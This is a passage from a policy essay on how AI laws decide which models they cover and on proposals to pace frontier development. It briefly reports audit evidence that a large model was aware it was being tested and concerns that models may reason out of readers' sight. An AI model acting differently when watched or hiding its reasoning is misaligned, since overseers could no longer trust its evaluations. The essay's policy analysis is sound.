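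Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, so his claim about OpenAI's models needs confirmation from OpenAI. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

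Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, cutting the threshold tenfold would make up for about three years and four months of progress, which is less time than has passed since Matheny first suggested the threshold.

### Keeping the law current

A legislature can let officials change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. SB 53 only allows a state department to recommend changes. Delegation is much faster than passing another statute, but unelected officials may change the definition between the time a company plans a product and the time it releases it. Giving legislators a veto and companies a few months' notice would address much of this problem.

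Scheduled reviews keep the decision with elected legislators, but they are slow compared with the growth of AI capabilities. The time horizon grows about 7-fold in a year if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. California's department will send its first recommendations to the legislature at the start of 2027, and legislators will then need to pass a bill to enact them. The review would be more useful if events could also trigger it, such as a serious incident or a leading model falling below the threshold.

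Codes of practice are better for setting technical methods than for deciding which companies the law covers. The EU's code was quick to write, but it is voluntary and following it doesn't prove compliance with the law. Voters are also unlikely to find out which of its nearly one thousand participants suggested a particular sentence.

Revenue is the most predictable test, because a company knows its own accounts and better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold obsolete. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a law that requires developers to meet both the revenue and compute tests leaves out large developers whose models are trained with less than 10^26 operations. California could cover these developers by applying the law to any company that develops general-purpose models and earns over $500 million a year, whatever compute its models use. This would bring more harmless models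 under the law, which seems tolerable if developers must publish safety information, but less so if they must wait for a licence.

Of the ways to decide which models a law covers, testing their capabilities comes closest to measuring what lawmakers are worried about. The 2026 federal order does this with a test of hacking ability. However, a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has finished training the model, and a test can become too easy to measure newer models, as METR's did at task lengths of 16 hours. Publishing the test makes it easier to game, but keeping it classified, as the federal government does, prevents the public from checking whether officials apply it fairly.

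No single method fixes the problem. The most practical arrangement is probably to use compute as an early filter and let a regulator add models that do well on capability tests, which is roughly how the EU's law already works. The regulator should have to publish its reasons for adding a model, and the developer should be able to appeal. Otherwise, the gain in speed won't justify the loss of accountability.

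### Slowing development instead

The alternative to passing laws faster is to slow down AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't specify how much these tools should slow development.

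In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more specific proposal for legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He also said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for security and alignment research, according to 机器之心.

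If a hypothetical lab produced a much stronger model every six months and stopped all research during the proposed wait, its cycle would stretch to eight or nine months. A doubling time of 131 days would then become roughly 175 to 196 days, close to the average for 2019 to 2025. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working. The 90-day wait would also be too short to pass a new law, since every enacted recommendation compared earlier took longer. It might be long enough for a regulator with existing powers to test the model and order changes.

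On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the measure useful and thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures even though doing so was somewhat against its interests. He also noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which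 perplexity doesn't capture.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply but argued against basing a limit on them. To illustrate the problem, he compared OpenAI's models on pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
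|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pre-training loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Labs could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text but no less dangerous. They would still welcome a limit as one part of a larger system.

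Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Among four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score in Anthropic's automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He accepts that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. The evidence for either concern is too weak to base a law on.

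A limit on the compute that labs use to make AI more capable might be harder to evade. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

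The cap would depend on a definition that companies have an incentive to stretch. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt safety research and some other work, but would rather count some harmless research by mistake than miss research that speeds up AI. That is the right way to err if the aim is to slow progress, though it would also slow some useful work.

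David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies are proposing the rules, and each seems to prefer a standard that suits it. They can also afford evaluators and auditors more easily than a start-up can. But a limit on the most capable models would be a poor way to protect a monopoly, because it would hold back the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up. Capture is a greater danger in the details, such as who qualifies as an independent evaluator and how much evidence a company may redact.

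A harder objection is that slowing a few American labs won't slow everyone. Many plans for an international agreement rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. As backslashN observes, Anthropic's disclosure weakens these plans, because a frontier model that needs fewer than 10^26 operations is easier to train on an unmonitored cluster. Larsen and Dean don't expect their cap to be enough either, and want governments to spend the extra year building a more durable system. The recommendations that became rules took a median of ten months, so a year could be enough for a bill that legislators had already agreed on, but in December 2026 Congress had three competing bills and hadn't agreed on any of them.
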